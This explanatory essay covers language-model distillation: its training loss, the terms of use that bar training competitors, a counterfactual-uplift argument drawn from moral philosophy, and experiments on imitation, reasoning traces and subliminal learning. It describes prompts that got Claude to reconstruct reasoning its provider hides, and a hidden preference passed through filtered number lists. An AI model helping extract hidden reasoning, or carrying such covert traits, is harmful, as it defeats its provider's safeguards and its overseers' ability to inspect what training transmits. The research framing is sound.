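# How a language model's answers help competitors as training data, whatever the answers explain

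## How one model's answers become another model's training data

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). With language models, a developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves each prompt with its response (a pair called an exchange), and trains the student to respond in the same way. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's parameters or training data. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes distillation as a legitimate method that reduces the resources needed to reach more advanced capabilities.

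A language model's answer can therefore help a rival developer in two ways. Someone at the rival firm can learn from reading it, or the firm can train a model on it. Because of how training works, training on the answer works even when it contains nothing the firm's engineers did not already know.

### Tokens and the training loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, so that some continuations become more likely and others less.

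Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. Take a prompt $x$ and a teacher's response made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $q_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's preceding tokens. A token to which the student assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one assigned 0.05 adds about 3. The training program calculates how each parameter affects the sum and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. Most of the correction comes from tokens that the student probably wouldn't have written itself.

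The sum includes every token of the response, so it covers the layout, the order of the steps and the decision to check one thing before another, as well as any facts. No term measures whether the response is new or instructive to a person.

### Full probabilities and plain text

The technique is older than chatbots. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to transfer what a large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, has learned to a network small enough to serve many users cheaply. It builds on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. The models in the paper classified images and speech sounds. The small network (the student) learned from all the probabilities that the larger network or group (the teacher) gave to the possible labels, called "soft targets", whereas ordinary training uses only the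 correct label, a "hard target".

The probabilities of the wrong answers turn out to be informative. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, in their example, but a far larger chance than of passing for a carrot, and a student that sees these ratios learns which things resemble which. The difficulty is that the ratios often sit among numbers too small to affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by introducing a temperature $T$ into the formula that turns a network's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

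$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raising $T$ above its normal value of 1 flattens the distribution. Suppose, as Hinton and colleagues do, that the teacher assigns an image a probability close to 1 of being a 2, one in a million of being a 3, and one in a billion of being a 7. At a temperature of 20, the relative weights of 2, 3 and 7 become roughly 1, 0.5 and 0.35, and the student can learn from them. When the correct labels were known, the researchers added a second loss term for predicting them, usually with a much lower weight.

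The researchers tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, the student, made 146 after ordinary training. When the student also had to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set once they had corrected a single number that made it too unlikely to answer "3". They chose the size of that correction using test performance, which inflates the figure somewhat, but the student had still learned to recognise a digit it had never seen from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when classifying other digits. In speech recognition, a single student kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging ten models.

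*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that a student model with the same capacity as its teacher can match or outperform it.

An outside customer gets less information from the teacher than these researchers did. Customers reach a commercial language model through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which a program sends prompts and receives responses), which usually returns only text. The teacher may have given one word a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and a third 0.1, but the customer sees only the word that the software picked, so each token in the response is a hard target.

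Much of the lost information returns with volume. If the software draws each token $y$ according to the teacher's probabilities $p$, then the average loss on the drawn tokens equals the loss on the full distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log q_\theta(y)\right] = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log q_\theta(v)$$

The sum on the right runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and it is what a student would minimise if it were trained on all of the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1. Training on a single response therefore gives a noisy estimate of this sum, and the noise shrinks as the developer collects more responses. If the provider or customer adjusts how the software draws tokens, the student learns the adjusted distribution. Hinton and colleagues could read the teacher's probabilities directly, whereas an API customer has to buy many responses to estimate them.

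Text also varies in how much of the teacher model's work it shows. Many current models write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer, including failed attempts and corrections. The trace may be more useful than the answer for training a student model, because it provides a target for each intermediate step, and the answer may omit most of those steps. Partly for this reason, many providers show customers only a summary of the trace. Anthropic returns a reference to Claude's raw reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and says it does this to reduce the risk of unauthorised distillation. This protection is partial, because customers can ask for reasoning in the visible response. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step.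 Such a reconstruction can be used as training text even though it may differ from what the model did the first time.

### Three uses of a teacher

Besides having the teacher write example responses, a developer can have it grade the student's work or set the student new problems.

Grading belongs to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces its own attempts and a score, the reward, determines which of them become more likely. The student might write eight answers to one prompt. The teacher receives all eight along with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and returns a number for each. In the simplest version of the method, each answer then contributes

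$$-(r - b)\,\log q_\theta(y \mid x)$$

to the loss, where $r$ is the teacher's score and $b$ is a baseline such as the average score of the eight. Answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less so. The logarithm is the one from supervised fine-tuning, but $y$ is now the student's own text. The teacher has supplied a judgement of quality and not a word for the student to imitate. Anthropic reports rubric-based grading requests that made Claude serve in exactly this role.

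New problems are useful because reinforcement learning needs a great many of them, each with a way to tell success from failure. A teacher can write a programming exercise along with the tests that a correct program must pass. The student then attempts the exercise, a computer runs the tests, and the result becomes the reward, with no further need for the teacher. In the same account, Anthropic says the prompts it saw had two main aims, to collect high-quality responses for direct training and to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

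In practice, laboratories combine these uses. Anthropic's later report describes one laboratory that had Claude score and filter training data, write tasks, supply solutions and implement the tests. Of these uses, only example responses give the student the teacher's own wording to copy. A student that learned from the teacher's grades or exercises may write nothing like the teacher.

### What a reader gains and what a student gains

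In AI safety, "uplift" usually means how much more someone can achieve with a model's help than without it. A rival developer can get explanatory uplift from reading and understanding the model's answers, and training uplift from using them to train another model. The answer to a routine request can provide training uplift even if it teaches the developer nothing new.

A user might paste in a short function that should sort a list and complain that the order sometimes comes out wrong. The function repeatedly passes along the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, but its inner loop stops one place early and never reaches the last element. A strong model might first work through the list 2, 3, 1 by hand and find that the function returns it unchanged. It might then trace the fault to the loop's upper limit, raise that limit by one and change nothing else. Finally, it might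 try an empty list, a list with one element and a list with repeated values, add a test for each, and explain the fault in two sentences.

An engineer at a rival AI company who reads this answer learns that a loop ended too soon. Introductory programming textbooks cover that mistake, and the answer has no bearing on how to build a language model, so its explanation gives the company almost no help.

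Now the company puts the same exchange into a fine-tuning set. The broken function and the complaint are the prompt, and every token of the answer is a target. The student, a weaker model, might have rewritten the whole function at once, or changed the wrong line and said the bug was fixed. Where the teacher starts working through 2, 3, 1, the student would have predicted something else, so the loss is high and training pushes the student towards trying a small case before changing the code. Training also pushes it towards making the one-character repair, checking the empty list and keeping the explanation short. The answer demonstrates all of these behaviours without stating any of them as advice.

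Training on one exchange changes the student model very little. Only experiments can settle whether thousands of such exchanges give the student a habit that carries over to other bugs, or to problems outside programming. The example does show that explanatory uplift depends on what the reader already knows or could look up, while training uplift depends on how differently the teacher and the student would handle a task. That difference can be large even on a task that every engineer at the company finds trivial. Conversely, a page explaining an unpublished training method could be very useful to an engineer but add almost nothing as one example among a hundred thousand in a fine-tuning set.

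### Permission and terms of use

Anthropic says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A company needs no permission to distil a model it owns, and it can also permit outsiders to do so. The May 2025 edition of OpenAI's Services Agreement for business customers prohibited using output to develop competing AI models, with two exceptions. Customers could build models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they did not distribute or sell them, and they could fine-tune the models that OpenAI offers for customisation. A customer could thus have one OpenAI model write examples and train another OpenAI model on them. A newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

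The large providers all forbid, in similar words, using their models' answers to train a competitor. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, forbid them to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and separately prohibit extracting output automatically. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services". The OpenAI and Anthropic documents also state that the customer owns the output. A customer may therefore own a text and be free to publish it or build a product around it, but have agreed not to train a rival model on it.

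Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model without authorisation. The student model's loss function is the same as in permitted distillation. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, alleges that several Chinese laboratories have run such campaigns against Claude.

Breaking one of these clauses is primarily a breach of contract, and a contract generally binds only those who accepted it. A developer who trains on exchanges that a customer posted online or sold may never have agreed to the provider's terms. Anthropic's clause partly covers this case because it also forbids customers from supporting a third party's attempt to do what it prohibits.

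## Why weighing answers one at a time misses their value as training data

Terms of use settle what a customer may do with a model's answer, but not how much the answer would help a rival developer. People who assess the risks of AI models usually estimate that kind of help one answer at a time. For an answer $a$ and an outcome $O$ that they would rather prevent, they compare the chance of the outcome if the model gives the answer with the chance if it declines:

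$$U(a) = P(O \mid a) - P(O \mid \text{no } a)$$

The difference $U(a)$ is the answer's counterfactual uplift. It is counterfactual because the second term describes a world in which the user does not have this answer.

The two terms are almost equal when the answer is common knowledge. If the rival firm's engineer would find the fault in the sorting function 99 times in 100 with the model's help, and 98 times in 100 with a textbook or a colleague, the uplift is one percentage point. The uplift in her employer's chance of building a better language model is smaller still.

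The test works well for the cases people usually have in mind. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how it wants its models to behave, lists counterfactual impact among the factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves, and gives freely available information as its example. It discusses a user who asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or cautious, and the information is easy to find online, so an explanation gives a malicious reader little. But Anthropic wants Claude to hesitate more over a request for step-by-step instructions for making such gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere.

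In both examples, the answer has its effect through a person who reads it. The formula still holds when the answer becomes a training example, but its terms are easy to get wrong.

### What would replace the answer

The second term depends on what the developer would use instead. A textbook is a good substitute for the engineer, because it has the explanation she wants, but a poor one for the student model, because fine-tuning on a textbook page makes a model better at continuing textbook pages. A developer who wants the student to handle users' complaints about broken code the way the teacher does needs responses to such complaints.

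The developer could get similar responses by hiring programmers to write them, collecting them from public forums, keeping the student model's own attempts that pass a set of tests, or using a different teacher model. These sources differ in price and quality, and neither depends on the fact that every textbook covers off-by-one errors. If a skilled programmer needed 20 minutes to write one good answer, writing 100,000 would take more than 33,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work, even if all the facts in them were freely available.

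### Whose purpose matters

An assessor who applies the test also tends to consider what the user wants. That makes sense for the household chemicals, since the person reading the answer is the one who might misuse it. But other people can use a transcript after the conversation ends. Someone who uses a model through a cheap reseller for homework help may not know that the reseller keeps a copy, which it can sell to a developer.

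The first term of the formula therefore has to cover everyone who may later hold the text. Reading the conversation more carefully doesn't help, because the user has told the truth. Anthropic observes that when a user gives false context to get help, most people would agree that part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to that user. But in the homework case nobody has deceived the model, and the user may know less than the reseller about what will happen to the text.

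### A worked example with invented numbers

The largest error comes from treating the single answer as the thing that has value. The numbers in the following example are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. A developer collects $n$ answers to programming questions from one teacher, trains a student on them, and measures how many more new problems the student then solves. The gain in percentage points is

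$$V(n) = 40\left(1 - e^{-n/30{,}000}\right)$$

The gain approaches a limit of 40 points, with each further answer adding less than the one before, as happens when later answers mostly demonstrate habits the student already has.

| Answers collected | Gain (points) | Added by one answer at that stage | That amount times the number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.0013 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 11.3 | 0.00096 | 9.6 |
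| 30,000 | 25.3 | 0.00049 | 14.7 |
| 50,000 | 32.4 | 0.00025 | 12.6 |
| 100,000 | 38.6 | 0.00005 | 4.8 |

With 100,000 answers, the student gains about 38.6 points. If the teacher had declined one request, the gain would have been about 0.00005 points lower. On a test of 1,000 problems, each counting for 0.1 points, that is roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving one fewer problem. An assessor who weighed each of the 100,000 answers separately would correctly find its effect negligible.

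Adding up the answers' separate contributions understates their combined value. Multiplying the last answer's contribution by 100,000 gives 4.8 points, about an eighth of the real gain. The sum is too low because each calculation assumes that the other 99,999 answers stay in place. Removing one answer makes little difference when the rest can make up for it, but removing all of them would eliminate the gain.

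One could instead add the answers in order and credit each with what it contributed when added. Those credits sum to 38.6, but the first answer would receive about 28 times as much credit as the last, even if the two were equally good and the developer had collected them in an arbitrary order.

These results depend on how gains grow with the amount of training data, which has to be measured by experiment. If every answer added the same amount, multiplying the last answer's contribution by the number of answers would give the right total. If training achieved nothing until the collection reached some minimum size, almost every answer would seem to add nothing, and the one that brought the collection to that size would seem to produce the whole gain.

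The calculation so far compares training on the teacher's answers with no such training at all. A developer whom one provider turns away may go to another. Suppose a second teacher would have given the student 30 points. The uplift from the first provider's whole policy of answering is then

$$38.6 - 30 = 8.6 \text{ points}$$

A policy here means a rule for responding to a whole class of requests. Estimating answer by answer gives a value near zero, and crediting the provider with everything the student learned gives 38.6, but neither figure measures the difference the provider's choice makes.

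### The problem of collective harm

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about acts that matter collectively but hardly at all individually. Much of the modern debate goes back to *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes, by his own later summary, was to ignore the combined effects of people's acts.

In one of his cases, many wounded men lie in a desert, intensely thirsty. Each of many helpers has a pint of water and can pour it into a cart that will take it to the men to share equally. One pint gives each man an extra drop, which he may not notice. If effects that nobody notices don't count, no helper has any reason to contribute, although together they can relieve a great deal of suffering. In a companion case, many torturers each raise the current on many victims by an amount no victim can feel.

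Such cases are awkward for consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. The philosopher Julia Nefsky calls the difficulty "the Problem of Collective Harm". Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that consequentialists can solve it with ordinary expected values. His main example is buying a chicken. A butcher doesn't order a new bird for each one he sells, but he might order 25 more whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases then change nothing. A shopper who doesn't know the day's total has one chance in 25 of making the difference between one order and the next, and that order affects 25 chickens:

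$$\frac{1}{25} \times 25 = 1$$

The expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken's suffering, just as if the butcher had ordered a replacement for every sale.

Kagan calls this a triggering case. He contrasts it with apparent cases of imperceptible difference, such as a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to feel. He denies that such cases are possible in a form that would trouble a consequentialist. The victim says he is in no pain with all the switches off and in agony with all of them on. If no single switch changed how he felt, his report would never change, and he would still say "no pain" with every switch on. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel, and someone who flips a switch without knowing which one matters is taking a risk like the shopper's.

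In 2011 Nefsky published a reply to Kagan that challenged the appeal to expected consequences in cases where no precise fact settles whether the outcome is harmful. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach "untenable" for the reasons she gave. Mark Budolfson also rejects the expected-value response in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018). According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), he argues that someone who learns how much slack a supply chain has may have good reason to think that the threshold is far away, and that one purchase is much less likely to matter than the average suggests.

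Both criticisms have counterparts in training. No exact number of answers makes a student a serious competitor to its teacher, which is the kind of vagueness Nefsky has in mind. Slack is also common, because a developer may collect more answers than it needs and discard some before training. Kagan would reply to the vagueness that a test score is a number, so some answers must change it even if "serious competitor" has no sharp boundary. That seems right, but it shows only that a single answer has some expected effect, not that the effect is large.

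In the chicken case, the expected effect equals a full share because the butcher orders as many birds as he sells. In the worked example, an equal share of the gain would be 38.6 divided by 100,000, or about 0.00039 points per answer, but removing one answer lowers the developer's gain by only about 0.00005 points. Kagan rejects equal shares, arguing that a person's share of a group's results doesn't show what that person's own act changed. Parfit (1988) came to a similar view in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft in which he withdrew his earlier appeal to group effects and argued that a consequentialist needs only the effects of single acts. His outline for a missing part of the draft allows equal shares only where the average effect of an act matches its marginal effect, the difference made by one more act. Where the two differ, he would use the marginal effect.

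Even philosophers who think tiny contributions matter would assign a tiny value to each answer in a large collection if they judged the answers one at a time. If 100,000 unconnected people had written the answers, it would be hard to say whether any of them had a reason to stop. But one company trained the teacher model and decides whom it serves. Parfit's draft includes a variant of the torture case with the same structure. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turned a switch many times on a single victim. No single turn made a perceptible difference, but the victim ended up in severe pain, and we can say who caused it without a theory of collective harm. Helping a competitor is nothing like torture morally, but in both cases one agent produces all the small effects and can choose whether to produce the total. That is true however the dispute between Kagan and his critics is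 resolved.

### From single acts to policies

Judging a policy may look like asking "what if everyone did that?", an old test that Kagan and Parfit both decline to use. Kagan objects that using it means condemning an act for results the act doesn't have. Parfit thinks ignoring what other people will actually do can be disastrous. Someone who helps as though everyone else were cooperating may make things worse when they aren't.

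The same parameters produce a model's response to every similar request, so a change in training alters all of those responses together. A change in the rules for accounts likewise affects every request those accounts send. A consequentialist can therefore treat a provider's policy change as a single act with many effects and evaluate it by what it brings about, including what the developer would do next, without imagining that other companies behave differently from the way they do.

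Within one conversation this is less clear, because the model can affect only the response it is writing. Even so, Anthropic advises Claude to think of its decisions as "more like *policies* than individual choices", because so many people send it messages. The company recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would cause harm. Claude can answer others even if most senders mean ill, because they could do little damage or because the remaining users benefit a great deal.

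Suppose that one of the 1,000 people who send the request to repair the sorting function is a developer collecting training data. If Claude answers, 999 people get working code and the developer gets an example worth 0.00005 points. Answering is clearly better. The same reasoning favors answering the next programming question, and each of the 100,000 questions that the developer sends.

Imagining 1,000 users who send the same message misses distillation, because a developer collecting training data sends many different messages from one organisation. The exercise adds up the effects of answering one message across all its senders, while the developer's gain adds up across all the messages it sends. The exercise can therefore favour answering each message even though the developer's total gain reaches 38.6 points.

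The exercise would include an answer's value as training data if it were widened to cover how a model should respond to ordinary programming questions in general, given that one sender in 1,000 saves every answer for training. That question concerns a whole service, and most of the facts needed to answer it, such as how many requests an organisation has sent and through how many accounts, aren't visible in a single conversation.

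Anthropic also suggests that thinking about policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into innocuous-looking chunks. This comes closer to the problem of training data because it considers several messages together. But a careful reader who put the chunks of a harmful task together could recognise the result as harmful, such as a complete set of instructions. Someone who put all 100,000 repairs in a fine-tuning set together would still see only repairs, though the volume and regularity of the requests might give the developer away.

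The document says that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and that Claude doesn't have to act as if it were the last line of defence. If the work is divided this way, the exercise can give sound advice about a single message, while most of the responsibility for dealing with distillation falls on Anthropic, which can see the traffic.

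### If another provider would answer anyway

A provider might argue that refusing is pointless because the developer will use a competitor's model instead. Another model is the right kind of substitute for this purpose, unlike a textbook that contains the same facts. The argument fully holds when the competitor's model is just as good a teacher and is certain to be available.

In Parfit's water cart example, a helper who arrives with his pint when the cart is already full has no reason to add it, because one pint would run over the side and the wounded men would receive exactly what they would have received without him. Kagan accepts the parallel conclusion about chickens. If a shopper knows that exactly 66 other people will buy one today, and that the butcher orders only at multiples of 25, she also knows that a 67th purchase changes nothing. There is then no consequentialist objection to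 buying it, unless the purchase has other effects, such as encouraging other people to buy chickens. The blog post *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) defends the same verdict for harms that others are certain to cause whatever one does, and argues that the fault lies with those others, not with the moral theory.

Real alternatives are rarely certain or equal. In the worked example the second teacher is worth 30 points, not 38.6, which leaves 8.6. If there were also a one-in-five chance that the second provider would turn the developer away, the expected uplift of the first provider's policy would be

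$$0.8 \times 8.6 + 0.2 \times 38.6 = 14.6 \text{ points}$$

The second teacher would also have to be strong on the same tasks and able to supply as many answers at a price the developer would pay.

Each provider may also be the other's excuse. Suppose the developer trains on whichever available teacher is better, and has no third choice. Its gains, in points, are then:

| | Second provider answers | Second provider declines |
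|---|---|---|
| **First provider answers** | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| **First provider declines** | 30 | 0 |

If only the first provider declines, the gain falls by 8.6 points. If only the second declines, the gain doesn't change, because the developer already prefers the first. If both decline, the gain falls by 38.6 points. The separate effects add up to much less than the joint effect because each is calculated with the substitute still available, as was also true of the separate effects of 100,000 answers. If the two teachers were equally good, each provider could truthfully say that refusing alone would not reduce the gain.

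Parfit calls a situation like this a flat valley. Neither party can improve the outcome alone, but both can by acting together. If trying does no harm, a consequentialist should try whenever there is any chance that the other party will too. But turning customers away hurts the provider and any honest user it mistakes for a distiller. Parfit points out that even a small harm changes the problem, because a party that acts alone then makes the outcome slightly worse. So whether a provider should hold back depends on what the other provider is likely to do.

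### What a refusal achieves

Declining one ordinary request has almost no effect, as the per-answer test implies. The effect may be even smaller than 0.00005 points, since the developer can rephrase the question, send it from another account or do without the answer. The argument about collections doesn't make refusing that one request worthwhile.

Refusing requests at random would do little better. If the provider declined half of the developer's requests, the collection would shrink to 50,000 answers, but the gain would fall only from 38.6 to 32.4 points, because the remaining answers would contribute more than the lost ones. The developer could also make up the loss by sending twice as many requests. If a second teacher offered a gain of 30 points, the developer would do better to switch only once refusals kept the collection below about 41,600 answers. Further refusals would then have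 no effect on the student, since the developer would already have switched.

If the argument supports any measures, then, it supports ones that act on the collection of answers as a whole. A model that avoided writing sorting functions would inconvenience its users without protecting anything.

### An argument against every good answer

If an answer can help a competitor as training data whatever its subject, then so can a well-written condolence letter or a clear explanation of a tax form or of fractions. A critic could fairly object that this argument counts against every good answer on every subject, leaving a model no choice but to refuse or answer badly.

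Any answer that the teacher handles better than the student would is potential training material, as the premise states, but the conclusion about refusing needs two further claims. The first is that the rival's gain is a harm. The calculations above give the size of the gain but don't show that it is bad, and people who use the rival's model may benefit from it. Lost business also isn't obviously a harm of the kind that Anthropic asks Claude to avoid on the company's behalf. Under the constitution, those are only harms that reach Anthropic specifically because Claude performed the action, and Claude shouldn't otherwise privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help. Anyone who thinks the gain is harmful has to explain what the rival would do with the better model, or why the way it obtained the answers matters.

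The other missing claim is that the harm outweighs what other people lose. If one request in 1,000 comes from the developer, it receives 100,000 of every 100 million answers. Refusing all 100 million requests would deprive honest users of 99.9 million answers to lower one student model's score by 8.6 points. Anthropic's constitution states that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice. Giving everyone deliberately worse answers would also hurt honest users, and the constitution forbids the model from doing so while implying that the answers are its best.

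Good answers on any subject can be used as training data, so this use gives little guidance about which subjects a model should avoid. A distiller's requests differ from other requests in how many there are, who ends up with the answers, and how much of the teacher model's reasoning the answers contain. Suppose a provider barred its model from discussing machine learning but let it repair any function a customer sent. A rival's engineers would miss some explanations, but a rival that wanted 100,000 repaired functions as training examples could still collect them all.

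## Experiments on what a student model learns beyond what the answers say

Since 2023, researchers have trained student models on chatbots' answers under controlled conditions. The first careful results suggested that training on 100,000 repaired functions would make a rival's model resemble the chatbot but not make it much better.

### Style without ability

By the spring of 2023, several groups had fine-tuned freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these imitations came close to the original. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by training student models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from public sources. In blind comparisons on 255 new prompts, about 70 paid raters judged the student's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's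 about 70% of the time.

On standard tests of factual recall, general knowledge and programming, however, the students did no better after this training than before, and sometimes did worse. They had mostly learned how ChatGPT's answers look. Before training, a student wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% found when ChatGPT answered a second time. Raters without expert knowledge or much time could easily mistake confident, well-organised text for correct text.

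The results changed when the training data resembled the test. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on the Natural Questions test, and trained student models on those alone. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test.

| Training data | Student with 7 billion parameters | Student with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
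| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

The larger student thus closed 7 points of the 11-point gap with its teacher. The "false promise" in the title refers to copying a model's full range of abilities, and the paper describes copying one narrow skill as far more feasible.

Gudibande and colleagues explained this by arguing that a model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on what it already knows. They expected open-source developers to gain more from better base models (the models that pretraining produces) than from more imitation data. They acknowledged that they had tried only supervised fine-tuning, with simple ways of collecting data, and had not used ChatGPT to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

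### What reasoning traces added

Those students learned from finished answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces, along with several smaller models trained on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1's help. A project called s1 soon tried something similar with 1,000 examples. Both reported strong results in competition mathematics. They used different teachers and chose their examples differently, so comparing them doesn't show how the number of examples affects performance.

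Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, examined more closely what a student learns from such traces. Their main student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 17,000 of R1's traces and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. Its score rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from 5 problems to 17. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it rose from 48.9% to 57.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first commercial reasoning models, scored 44.6% on AIME and 59.1% on LiveCodeBench.

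Another of their comparisons bears directly on whether a user could have found an answer elsewhere. The researchers trained the student on about 4,600 traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview, another open reasoning model from Alibaba, solved mathematics problems. They also trained a fresh copy of the student on short worked solutions from the public dataset that had supplied the problems. Before training, the student averaged 54.2% on four mathematics tests. Training on the traces raised the average to 66.3%, and training on the short solutions lowered it to 43.8%.

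The student's scores differed by more than 22 points between the two training sets, although an assessor who asked only whether the solutions were already public would have seen little difference between the sets. The comparison is imperfect because the solutions and the traces also had different writers. Training on traces also increased the student's output from 825 to about 15,900 tokens per AIME problem, so it had much more working to draw on when it answered.

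### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

To find out which features of the traces mattered, Li and colleagues altered them in different ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. To change the content of individual steps, they used traces that ended in a wrong answer, replaced digits with random ones, or removed sentences containing words such as "wait". To break the connection between steps, they shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems' traces, leaving the final written solution intact.

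| Traces used for training | Average on four mathematics tests (%) | Change from the original student (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 54.2 | – |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 | +12.1 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | +8.9 |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2 | +10.0 |
| 70% of the digits random | 62.0 | +7.8 |
| All digits random | 2.7 | −51.5 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | +8.8 |
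| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | +1.9 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | −4.7 |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5 | −9.7 |

(The table in the paper prints 56.7 as the original student's average. Its four scores average 54.2, the figure the paper uses elsewhere, and the changes above start from that.)

Traces with wrong answers kept about three quarters of the gain, and traces in which 70% of the digits were random kept nearly two thirds. A person who tried to learn mathematics from the random-digit traces would be worse off than with no text at all, since the traces might teach them false arithmetic. Training on those traces still produced a gain of 7.8 points. This result separates explanatory uplift from training uplift more clearly than any other described here.

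The student seems to have learned how to work through a problem, such as by trying an approach, checking it and going back when it fails. That would explain why it learned so little from shuffled steps, although each step was as correct as before. The student trained on fully shuffled traces still wrote long responses and used words that suggest reflection. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It had copied the style of reasoning without the benefit, much as the student models of 2023 had copied ChatGPT's lists.

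The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates these results. When every digit in the traces was random, the student lost nearly all its ability, presumably because it had learned to write random digits. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain mostly sound steps, so the wrong-answer experiment didn't remove all correct content. The tests are also small. On AIME, the student solved 12 problems after training on correct traces, 9 after wrong-answer traces and 7 after shuffled ones. A difference of two or three problems could be luck, though the pattern across four tests is more convincing.

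Another experiment suggests that the student already had much of the ability, and that training made it more reliable at finding solutions it could sometimes find before. Li and colleagues gave the original student up to 128 attempts at each problem in OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With 2 to 16 attempts, the original student did about as well as the fine-tuned one.

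This fits the older view that fine-tuning brings out what pretraining put in, and it helps explain where distillation fails. Seven of the eight students the researchers tried improved noticeably, but Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gained little on OlympiadBench. It had solved fewer than 10% of the problems there even with eight attempts, so it had little ability for the traces to bring out.

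It also matters for counterfactual uplift, because a developer whose student model sometimes answers correctly could instead train it on its own verified correct answers. Li and colleagues didn't test how much of the 12-point gain that would have produced.

### A preference hidden in numbers

The damaged traces and the tests still all came from mathematics. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) removed even this shared subject between training and testing. *Nature* published a version of their work in 2026.

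Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They use a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before a conversation, to tell the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards every response that contains anything else. The student trains on the remaining 10,000 lists without seeing the system prompt. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, and it often names the cat. According to Nief and colleagues, the original experiments produced the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but much less consistently in open models.

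The signal reaches the numbers because the instruction about cats slightly changes the teacher's probability for every token, including digits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the signal lies in simple frequencies. They took lists from a neutral model and replaced each number with one drawn at random, matching how often a biased teacher started its lists with each number. The new lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of small research models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo, another family. The frequencies of a teacher's numbers can therefore carry much of the preference, but how much depends on the model.

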